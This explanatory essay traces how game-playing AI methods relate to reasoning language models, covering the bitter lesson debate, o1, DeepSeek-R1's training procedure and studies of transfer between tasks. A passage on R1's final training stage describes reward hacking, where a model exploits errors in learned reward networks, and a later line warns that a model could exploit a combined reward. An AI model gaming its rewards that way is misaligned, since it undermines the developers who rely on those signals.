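Amodei said Anthropic now sees reinforcement learning scale as pretraining does. Other companies have reported that scores on mathematics contests rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training time adds roughly the same number of points. Amodei said Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. He gave no figures, and Patel pointed out that there was no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning like the ones for pretraining. Amodei also has an interest in the answer because his company sells such models. His account is useful evidence of what one leading laboratory believes, but outsiders can't check it as they checked Chinchilla.

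Patel also asked why, if models are becoming general learners, companies pay for training exercises in using particular programs such as Excel or a web browser. Amodei replied that the aim is to cover a broad range of tasks, just as pretraining covered a broad range of text. By his account, GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly to other text, while GPT-2 did much better because it was trained on pages from across the web. He expects reinforcement learning to broaden in the same way, from mathematics contests to programming to many other tasks.

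If he is right, training on thousands of narrow exercises will produce a general ability, and the choice of exercises won't matter much. Otherwise, developers will have to keep adding exercises for each skill they want, and the model will be closer to a large bundle of specialised systems. He is least certain about work that no program can check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

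### Brooks's reply: the human work moves elsewhere

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week. In *A Better Lesson*, Brooks (2019) argued that successful systems still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. People build convolution into image networks because learning the same thing from examples would take many times more computation. They choose the network and the training procedure for each new problem. They also put knowledge into the data when they collect and label it, and Brooks thought this counted as building in knowledge just as much as writing it into the program.

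GPT-3 partly supports this. Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of compressed web text down to 570 gigabytes, using collections they considered good as a guide. They then trained on Wikipedia more than three times over but on less than half of the filtered web text, because they judged Wikipedia more valuable.

Defenders of scale reply that models still need human design, but that this work now serves many tasks at once. In 2019 Brooks could fairly say that most machine-learning problems needed their own network. With language models, developers design and train one network, and users apply it to tasks the developers never considered. This weakens Brooks's objection to general-purpose models, though his description of how people build them still largely holds.

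Brooks also objected to the amount of data and computing power that training required. Children can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from millions. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, was slowing down, and training had already become too expensive for individuals and most university departments. He thought further progress this way was unsustainable. He was right about the universities, but progress continued because companies were willing to spend far more.

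Language models still learn less efficiently than people. Amodei accepts that people don't need trillions of words, and calls this a puzzle. He suggests that pretraining does some of what evolution did for us, since a human brain starts with a great deal of structure and a language model starts with random parameters. He may be right, but models would still need far more data than people do.

### Do language models follow the bitter lesson?

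Many people cite Sutton's essay as a reason to build larger language models, but he isn't sure it is one. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an earlier interview with Patel, he agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they also build in a lot of human knowledge. He expects them to run out of text, and thinks systems that learn from their own experience could then overtake them.

The supply of text limits scaling. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that training a model with 10 trillion parameters optimally would require 216 trillion tokens, about 150 times what Chinchilla used. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage because a model can learn from its own attempts at a problem, but only where there is a way to check whether they succeed.

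Sutton's deeper objection is that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts. A language model, he argues, has no goal in the world and doesn't change when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that predicting the next token is itself a process of guessing and correcting, and that models can identify and fix their mistakes within a single conversation. Sutton doesn't consider this enough, because the model's parameters stay the same afterwards.

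Patel then asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that researchers could have combined human knowledge with scalable methods in every earlier case, but in practice they had become attached to the human knowledge and lost. When Patel brought up the Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said that mathematics is different because finding a proof is a definite goal, and working out the consequences of assumptions is more like computation than learning how the physical world behaves.

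About a week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that learning by imitation complements reinforcement learning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had compared pretraining data to fossil fuel because its supply is limited. Patel used the same comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast to defend pretraining, saying that fossil fuels will run out but using them didn't lead civilisation to a dead end.

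The history of Go partly supports both views. AlphaGo succeeded after starting from human games, but AlphaGo Zero did better without them. AlphaGo Zero had a perfect simulator, though, and nobody has an equivalent for most of what language models do. Nor has anyone yet trained a system from experience alone that matches their range. Sutton may be right about the long run, but at present language models, which learned from people, are the strongest evidence that general-purpose systems work.

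### The transformer came from translation

In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design that made this scaling practical. They tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French, a task with standard test sets and an agreed scoring method. Its central operation, attention, also came from translation. Earlier networks had compressed each sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, and attention let them use the individual words as well. The transformer relied entirely on attention, so chips could process every word of a training passage at once.

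This is good evidence that new methods come from work on targeted problems. The strength of that evidence depends on what would have happened without the translation research. Branwen thought that older recurrent networks, which read a passage one word at a time, would probably have worked as well, at much greater expense. If so, translation research made general-purpose models cheaper and brought them sooner, but wasn't strictly necessary. Nobody has tested this by training an older recurrent network on a comparable scale.

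The transformer's origin may also limit where it works best. Orvieto (2026), in *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?*, accepts that keeping the design fixed and adding resources has brought steady progress in language and vision, but argues that the benefit is less clear in genomics. Large pretrained models of DNA are versatile, but given enough training data, simpler methods from the previous decade can still do better on particular tasks with a fraction of the computation. Orvieto would like networks designed around the features of DNA, most of which doesn't code for proteins and looks little like well-edited text. His own laboratory has tried this, but its new designs have so far brought only minor improvements on biological benchmarks.

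## The case that general models now use the methods of game-playing systems

Some researchers think that general-purpose models became strong at reasoning because developers applied methods that game-playing programs had used for years. On this view, the best current systems combine the trial-and-error learning of game-playing programs with the breadth of language models, which AlphaZero lacked.

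Hassabis writes that the latest Gemini models reason with some of the techniques his laboratory developed for AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that AlphaProof laid the foundation for the laboratory's most capable general models. He gives no technical details, so outsiders can't tell how much these systems contributed to Gemini. At Davos in early 2026, he said that large pretrained models would certainly be a key component of AGI, and that the only open question was whether they would be the only one, as Kantrowitz reports in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*. He guessed that AGI needs one or two more big ideas. One might be a way for a model to keep learning after its training ends, which he said AlphaZero's methods had achieved in games but nobody had yet achieved in a large general model.

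### Simulation, human data and experience

David Silver, lead author on the AlphaGo and AlphaZero papers, and Richard Sutton divide recent AI into three periods in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning mastered tasks that had a simulator and a clear reward, from backgammon to cooling data centres, but it did not extend to open-ended problems. In the era of human data, language models could do so many things that researchers "largely discarded" reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton think the field lost something by doing so, because a system that imitates people can't discover what people don't know. They expect a third period, the era of experience, to combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's ability to make its own discoveries.

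Silver and Sutton argue that a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, while one from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton think AI will have to do the same. They would therefore base rewards on measured consequences instead of human ratings. The reward could depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. A neural network would choose and combine the signals to suit each request.

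Silver and Sutton wrote that existing technology, with the right algorithms, was a good enough foundation for this. But neither now seems to favour language models as the starting point. Sutton was sceptical when Patel put the idea to him later in 2025, and Silver has started a company that uses no pretraining or human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

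### Poker and time to think

The clearest personal link between games and reasoning models is Noam Brown, who worked on poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and later on o1 at OpenAI. Brown writes in his lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), that the annual contest between poker programs had become a competition to build bigger models. In 2015 his team's program, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost. In 2017 its successor, Libratus, became the first program to beat top players at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em.

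The poker program Libratus could refine its strategy during play. This is harder in poker than in chess, where a player can find the best move from the current position alone. In poker, the right bet depends on which cards the opponent thinks you might hold, and that depends on how you would have played other hands. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) describes how the program first computes a rough strategy for the whole game. When play reaches a particular situation, the program computes a finer strategy for that situation, taking the rest of the game into account, and repeats this as the hand goes on.

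Brown says he saw the same benefit in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview, he estimated that thinking before acting was worth as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger. That range is wide and comes from one researcher's memory of several games, but even the low end is a large effect. Language models had nothing similar at the time. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), an interview from before he joined OpenAI, he pointed out that developers kept scaling up training while the computation used for each answer stayed fixed.

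In late 2021 Brown told Ilya Sutskever that AGI was far away, because language models had no general way to reason and finding one would take a long time. Sutskever agreed that they needed one but thought finding it might not be so hard. Brown later learned that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on the problem. So poker led Brown to the idea, but OpenAI thought of it without his poker work. Their project was rumoured to be code-named GPT-Zero, which would suggest that AlphaZero had impressed them too.

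General models took a lesson about using extra time from game-playing systems, more than a particular algorithm. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown said that Monte Carlo tree search worked in Go but not in poker, and that each game had needed its own way of using extra time.

### Trading training for search in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured the value of thinking time more carefully, using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using about 500 hours of computing in total on ordinary graphics chips. On each board, strength rose smoothly with training until it reached perfect play. Over most of that range, a program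 with twice its opponent's training compute won about two games in three.

Jones then varied how much each program searched before moving. On the 9×9 board, a program with a tenth of the training compute could play equally well by searching about 15 times as much. Jones was surprised that training and search could replace each other so easily. He suggested that search only has to improve play in the current position, while training has to improve it in every position the program might meet.

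Other researchers found that strength also rose predictably with compute in Connect Four and Pentago (*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, 2024). Hex, Connect Four and Pentago are all small games with simple rules, and the Hex experiments don't show that training compute can replace search compute at the same rate in language.

Still, Jones had measured the trade-off three years before o1, for very little money. Hex was the kind of model problem McCarthy had wanted chess to be. Research on language models also influenced work on games. Jones borrowed his whole approach from scaling laws for language and images, and he credits Jared Kaplan, who had led the work on language, with suggesting the experiment on search.

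### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Researchers call the steps that it writes out before answering a chain of thought.

Hunter Lightman, a member of the o1 team, told Sequoia Capital that he had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make language models better at mathematics. The company had built several systems specifically for mathematics, but one model trained with the new method scored higher than all of them. When Lightman read the model's reasoning, he saw it go back when it got stuck and try something else, which he hadn't expected from a program that predicts one token at a time. Brown said the team had discussed how to build in this behaviour, but it appeared almost by itself once they let the model think for longer. Lightman gave no scores, but there is little reason to doubt him, because he was reporting that a general method had done better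 than his own specialised work.

Brown also thinks the success of game-playing programs may have held the field back. He believes AlphaGo's early success depended on learning from human games, but many researchers came to see those games as an impurity, which he thinks is partly why they paid so little attention to OpenAI's early language models. If he is right, anyone who argues that work on games sped up the field has to account for the years when it drew talented people away from pretraining. Nobody has measured that delay, but Brown has no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

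Thinking time has grown quickly since then. According to Brown, o1 worked for seconds and its successor o3 for minutes. The OpenAI model that reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours. Developers now put tools and control loops, known as harnesses, around a model, and these can keep it working for days or weeks.

### Learning from checkable answers

OpenAI kept the details of o1's training secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and explained how it had trained it. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a form of reinforcement learning that works wherever a program can check the answer. It has four steps:

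1. The model receives a question and writes several complete answers, each with its own reasoning. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A verifier scores each answer. For mathematics, it compares the final result with the known solution. For programming, it runs the code on a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, checks that the model has put its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
3. The training procedure works out each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group.
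4. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

The advantage of an answer with reward r is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. If all four have the right format, the format reward is the same for each and cancels out, so we can use rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58.

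Leaving out one safeguard, the update tries to increase

average over the answers of (new probability / old probability) × A − β × drift

Drift measures how far the model has moved from an earlier version of itself, and β sets how much weight drift gets. Before the update, every ratio is 1 and the advantages add up to zero, so the average is 0. If the update made the correct answer 10% more probable and each wrong answer 5% less probable, the average would rise to about 0.065. The safeguard limits how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, so a lucky answer can't change the model too much.

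If three of the four answers had been correct, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. The method therefore responds most strongly to the rarer result in the group. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, the model would have had no difference to learn from.

The verifier checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning. Training then reinforces every step that led to the answer, whether or not it was useful. The method works because, over millions of answers, sound reasoning produces correct results more often.

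DeepSeek first trained a model with this method alone, giving it no examples of good reasoning to imitate, and called the result R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, roughly an eighth of the number of chess games AlphaZero played against itself. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. During training, the model's answers also became much longer, and it began to check its steps and try alternatives.

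### What didn't carry over from AlphaZero

The method is one of the policy-gradient methods, which run a program and then make the actions that earned the most reward more probable. OpenAI introduced the most widely used one, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in 2017, after testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. Developers later used PPO to tune language models towards answers that people preferred. PPO normally needs a second network, about as large as the model, to predict how much reward a partly written answer will earn. DeepSeek removed that network and compared each answer with the group average instead.

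AlphaZero depended on a network that predicts outcomes. DeepSeek used neither such a network nor tree search. Guo and colleagues describe DeepSeek's earlier attempt to use tree search, modelled on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. They divided answers into smaller parts, used Monte Carlo tree search to find good continuations, trained the model on the results, and repeated the process. This loop did not produce the steady improvement with text that it had produced in AlphaZero.

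One reason was that a language model can choose from tens of thousands of tokens at each of thousands of steps, while a chess position usually has only a few dozen legal moves. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, but this sometimes left the model stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also found it very difficult to train a network to judge unfinished answers, so the search had no reliable way to choose between branches. Tree search could still improve answers when paired with a judging network that DeepSeek had already trained, but DeepSeek struggled to get the model to improve repeatedly by learning from its own searches.

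Guo and colleagues say that this failure doesn't prove the approach can't work, and other researchers have kept trying. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts tree search back into training by treating each stretch of 256 tokens as a single move. A solution of 16,384 tokens then has at most about 64 moves, which is closer to the length of a board game. Longer stretches made the tree narrower and the search less likely to find a correct solution. Tree search may still be useful for training language models, but R1 shows that a model can become a strong reasoner without it.

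Self-play is also hard to carry over to language models. In the Latent Space interview, Brown compared them with AlphaGo, which learned from human games, then gained from search during play, and finally improved by playing against itself. Language models have pretraining and long chains of thought, but no real equivalent of the last stage. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads in theory towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, though KataGo's defeats show how far a real program can be from that ideal. Outside such games, Brown said, the theory no longer guarantees anything useful, and self-play in something like mathematics could produce very strange behaviour. Self-play can still work without the guarantee. Pluribus, a later program by Brown and Sandholm, learned six-player poker largely this way and beat professionals. Unlike poker,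 though, a mathematics problem has no opponent or winner.

The merger position is therefore right about reinforcement learning in general and the value of thinking time, but mostly wrong about AlphaZero's own algorithm, at least for R1. Gemini's Deep Think may be closer to AlphaGo, as Hassabis says, but of the two, outsiders can examine only R1.

### Why pretraining had to come first

Unlike AlphaZero, which started with random parameters, R1-Zero started from a 671-billion-parameter model already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. DeepSeek's work therefore depended on an enormous amount of human writing, although Silver and Sutton cite it as a success for data that a model generates itself.

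The results depended heavily on the size and quality of the pretrained model. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models wrote longer answers but began to repeat themselves, and their scores hardly improved. The method worked on models with 32 billion parameters or more. The one exception was a 7-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Alibaba had built specially for mathematics, which scored 22.3% on AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own tuned version. Narrower pretraining may have made up for its small size. Brown likewise thinks that training GPT-2 to reason would have achieved almost nothing.

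Training can learn from a question only if at least one answer in the group is right. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem has a 93% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. If its chance were one in a million, only about one group in 60,000 would contain a correct answer, and training would almost never have anything to reinforce. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because it played against itself, and one side wins a game of Go even when both play badly. Even its first games therefore gave it something to learn from, whereas a mathematics problem is just as hard when the model is weak.

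It is harder to say how much reinforcement learning adds to what a model has already learned. It might give the model new abilities, or it might only make the model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. The jump from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME doesn't show which. If every AIME problem were equally difficult, a model that succeeds 15.6% of the time would solve nearly all of them given enough attempts, and reinforcement learning could greatly raise its score without teaching it anything new. Real problems vary in difficulty, so this can't be the whole explanation.

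Guo and colleagues write that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. They think pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then select and strengthen the good ones. The pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with some web pages of answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have been trained on many examples of people and programs checking their work.

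Guo and colleagues also offer some evidence that reinforcement learning does more than select among answers a model could already give. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised the AIME score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length, only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. They argue that separate attempts can't build on each other, whereas a model can correct its mistakes within a long chain of thought. This is plausible, but R1 wasn't built from GPT-4o, so the gap also reflects other differences between the two models. A better test would give R1's own pretrained model thousands of attempts at each problem and look for problems that only R1 solves.

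Imitation improved smaller models more than reinforcement learning did. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and it scored 47.0% on AIME. A model of the same size trained to imitate 800,000 samples prepared with R1 scored 72.6%. SimpleFold similarly learned from AlphaFold 2's predictions.

### General models trained on narrow tasks

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used problems with clear measures of success, mostly in mathematics, programming, science and logic. Each is close to a targeted problem, as the term is used in this debate. Guo and colleagues conclude that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. These conditions are similar to Hassabis's criteria for choosing a scientific problem.

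R1 improved most where DeepSeek had aimed. The table compares it with DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model built on the same pretrained network.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest, % correct) | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, % of human entrants beaten) | 58.7 | 96.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, % fixed) | 42.0 | 49.2 |

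R1 improved far more at contest programming than at software repair, though both involve writing code. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on software repair because checking a repair to a large program takes a long time. They expected to fix this by doing more in the next version. Developers who work this way choose one target after another, much as people who favor working on targeted problems recommend, but they improve a single model instead of building a new system each time.

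R1-Zero was also a poor assistant. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer, and it scored only 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's replies to those of a reference model. DeepSeek raised this to 87.6% in the finished R1 by adding examples of good answers, including answers to writing and factual questions, and by adding rewards from networks trained to predict what people would prefer or consider safe. A model trained too long on such rewards learns to exploit the networks' mistakes instead of giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

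That is a reason for caution about Silver and Sutton's plan to have a neural network turn heart rates and exam results into rewards. The measurements might be hard to fake, but a model could still learn to exploit the way the network combines them.

Brown thinks critics overstate the need for a verifier. He calls Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes long reports, proof that reasoning models can succeed where nobody can easily check the result. The product does show that reasoning models are useful on such tasks, but it is weaker evidence of how they became good at them. The skill might come from broad pretraining, from exercises that a program can check, or from human ratings of the reports.

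R1 is still a general-purpose model in the ordinary sense, because it uses the same parameters to solve equations, write essays and answer questions about history. Its breadth comes largely from pretraining and its unusual strength in mathematics from narrow practice, so it supports both sides in part. Those who favour targeted problems can argue that someone had to choose the exercises and build the verifiers, while those who favour scale can argue that one fairly simple procedure covered all the exercises and that the resulting model beat systems built for a single purpose, as o1 did at OpenAI.

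Brown favors general methods, despite his years of work on games. In Texas hold'em, each player has one of only 1,326 possible pairs of hidden cards, and his poker techniques depend on the number of possibilities being about that small. Stratego has 40 hidden pieces and vastly more possibilities. Instead of extending his techniques to it, he would rather improve general reasoning and wait for a model that plays such games well without special preparation. He also expects better models to replace many of the harnesses that developers now build around them. But he recommends reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a company trains a general model further on its own tasks, because the company can reuse the data on the next model.

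Hassabis also expects specialised systems such as AlphaFold to remain separate tools that a general model uses. In *The Scientist and the Simulator*, Du argues that science needs this division of labour. Language models can read papers, propose hypotheses and plan experiments, and they do well where a field has enough theory to reason from. Cells are too complicated to reason about this way, so researchers need separate models that learn directly from measurements. Du thinks the two kinds of model require different data and experts, and that progress in one doesn't automatically bring progress in the other.

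Du's argument is strongest where measurements are slow. A verifier can check a mathematics answer in a fraction of a second, and DeepSeek used millions of such checks. Brown gives the example of drugs meant to extend human life, where testing a single candidate would take many years.

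## Whether training on one task improves others

DeepSeek improved a single model by training it on several kinds of checkable problem. How much such training achieves depends on transfer, meaning that training on one task improves performance on another. If skills transfer widely, a laboratory that trains a model on a targeted problem also improves it at tasks it wasn't trained to do. Otherwise, a model needs training on many kinds of task to become broadly capable. Amodei hopes that a wide enough range of exercises will produce a general ability, which would require a good deal of transfer.

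### From Gato to language-model agents

Unlike AlphaZero, DeepMind's Gato (2022) used the same parameters for every task. It was a transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters that learned 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gato learned mostly by imitating recordings of other agents, many of them specialists, and it reached at least half the expert score on about 450 tasks. This showed that one set of parameters can hold many skills, but not that learning one skill improves another. When DeepMind trained Gato further on tasks it had left out, the earlier training helped with some but not with the Atari game Boxing.

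*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents built from language models in one environment at a time and tested them in others. Scores in the unfamiliar environments rose by only about 3 points on average. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut its score on WebShop, a simulated online store, from 28.59 to 10.25.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) got a better result by training a model to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. The model's score on terminals rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in two areas that this stage of training didn't cover, from 52.0 to 63.5 in software engineering and from 20.2 to 32.0 in search. But these tasks all involve predicting what a computer system will return, so they have much more in common than poker and algebra do.

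### SPIRAL: learning from very small games

Kuhn poker is played with a jack, a queen and a king. The two players each put in one chip, receive one card and may bet one more chip. A player who holds the jack and faces a bet can't win, so calling loses two chips and folding loses one. To play well, you have to list the cases and compare their expected values, which is also useful in mathematics.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the habit carries over. They had Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained Alibaba model with 4 billion parameters, play against itself at Kuhn poker, noughts and crosses, and a simple trading game, rewarding it only for the result of each game. Like DeepSeek, they measured each result against an average, but they kept a separate average for each game and seat because one seat can have an advantage. If the first player at noughts and crosses averages +0.4,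 a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

They then gave the model eight tests, six in mathematics and two covering science and other academic subjects.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games played by a larger model | 39.7 |
| Self-play at Kuhn poker only | 43.4 |
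| Self-play at all three games | 44.5 |

More than half of the 10.5-point gain from these small games also appeared when the model merely imitated a larger one, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to lay out an answer. The gains were much smaller for models that had already received further training. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to reason rose from 60.4 to 61.8, and a tuned Llama model from Meta rose from 23.9 to 25.9.

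MATH500 has 500 questions, but each year's AIME test has only 30. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts per question on the smallest tests, which reduces the effect of luck on each question's score but doesn't make 30 questions a more representative sample. They also gave the untrained model worked examples on some tests but gave the trained models none, so the scores before and after training aren't fully comparable.

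### Attempts to repeat the result

For *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's published code on the same model. Its average score on the same eight tests rose by 4.4 points instead of 10.5, and half of that gain came from a single test. The score on AIME 2024 didn't change. On AMC 2023, another mathematics contest, it fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of two questions out of 40. The rerun may have been too short. Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for a training run, while Liu and colleagues used about 200.

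*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trained the same model on moves that a search program had ranked, and the model's mathematics scores also rose, although the effect varied between models. The three experiments appear to have used the same six mathematics tests, so we can compare their averages.

| Experiment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
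| SPIRAL, original | 32.4 | 42.9 |
| SPIRAL, rerun by Feng and colleagues | 31.1 | 35.0 |
| Self-play search distillation | 24.1 | 36.6 |

The scores before training should be nearly identical, since nobody had changed the model yet, but they differ by 8 points. Measured from the original SPIRAL baseline, search distillation's gain would be about 4 points instead of 12.5. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes the same problem in seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved reasoning. Chandak and colleagues tried to replicate the improvements but couldn't, because the papers had reported scores that were much too low for the models before reinforcement learning.

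Feng and colleagues also tried to increase transfer by having GPT-4 score the model's reasoning during play. Reasoning counted for more if it would still make sense outside the game or if it developed from turn to turn. This raised the average over the eight tests to 43.3. But they instructed GPT-4 to favour listing cases and calculating expected values, so the result is weaker evidence of what a model learns from games alone.

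### Snake and rotating objects

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. They trained it on 36,000 examples of Snake, in which two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 board, and 36,000 examples of a puzzle about whether an object has turned by 90° or 180°.

| Test | Questions | Before (%) | After (%) |
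|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | Several thousand | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 1,620 | 44.8 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of solid shapes | 2,000 | 54.9 | 81.7 |
| College subjects (MMMU) | 900 | 54.3 | 58.0 |

These tests are large enough that luck can't explain the bigger gains. As a control, Xie and colleagues trained the model on Snake with randomly chosen moves marked as correct, and the average over the first three groups of tests rose only from 49.1 to 49.4. With the right moves it reached 62.3, so the model had to learn something from playing well. Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, while the rotation puzzle helped more with questions about angles and lengths.

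The gain in mathematics is less convincing because some of it may have come from hints in the game prompts. GPT-4o wrote the hints, one of which was to find the nearest apple by calculating its distance along the grid. Without them, training on Snake raised the mathematics score only from 47.7 to 48.0, though it still raised the score on scenes of solid shapes to 80.4.

Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. That gap depends almost entirely on one of the two geometry tests, where MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the model it was built from scored 45.6%. A drop that large looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than a loss of geometry ability. MM-Eureka scored slightly higher than their model on the other test.

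### Games against mathematics and code

To find out whether games are especially good practice, researchers need to compare them with other training. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen3.5-4B with the same method, one on 100 game tasks, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. They then tested all three on 3,100 automatically generated puzzles and exercises from Reasoning Gym, giving each model three attempts per problem.

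| Training | Reasoning Gym (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0 |
| Programming | 59.0 |
| Mathematics | 62.3 |
| Games | 63.5 |

The copy trained on games scored 1.2 points higher than the copy trained on mathematics, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 2.0. That interval accounts only for the choice of problems. Each kind of training was run only once, and another run might have reversed the order. When answers were limited to about 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, the copy trained on mathematics did better.

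Part of the gain came from finishing more answers within the 32,000-token limit. The untrained model hit the limit on 22.6% of its answers, and the game-trained copy on 6.5%. Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out that training on mathematics and code also reduced how often models hit the limit, so this can't explain the differences between the three trained models.

Game training showed no benefit on tasks less like puzzles. The score on 183 contest mathematics problems went from 78.6% to 78.4%, and the score on 500 software repairs fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, which could be chance. SPIRAL's large gains in mathematics came from a model that had not yet learned to reason at length, whereas this model was already good at contest problems.

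An earlier result also suggests that gains after game training don't always come from skill at games. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a small model trained on the collection's games improved by 21.8% on algebra but remained poor at the games.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Developers train their models on far more mathematics than games, so transfer from mathematics matters more in practice. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models tuned to reason and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved at other tasks. Transfer seemed to depend on the training method, so they trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems, either by reinforcement learning or by imitating a larger model's solutions.

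Reinforcement learning and imitating long solutions both greatly improved the model's mathematics. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions and answering questions in conversation, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 45.7 to 53.2, while imitation lowered it to 21.1. Reinforcement learning probably preserves other abilities better because the model trains on its own answers, so its behavior changes less.

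Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The copy trained by reinforcement learning also improved at other kinds of reasoning, but much less of the benefit carried over than its index score of about 80 suggests. It went from 42.6% to 57.7% on science questions and from 29.7% to 40.6% on programming. The index is based on relative gains, which can be very large when the starting score is low. On ACPBench, a planning test, the model went from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%. Without that test, the index falls to about 15.

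Whether training on one task improves others also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

Transfer between two subjects can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on logic puzzles often improved mathematics, but *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on mathematics or science did little for puzzles. The second paper suggests that pretraining text contains few puzzles, so a model has to train on them directly.

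### New skills or existing ones?

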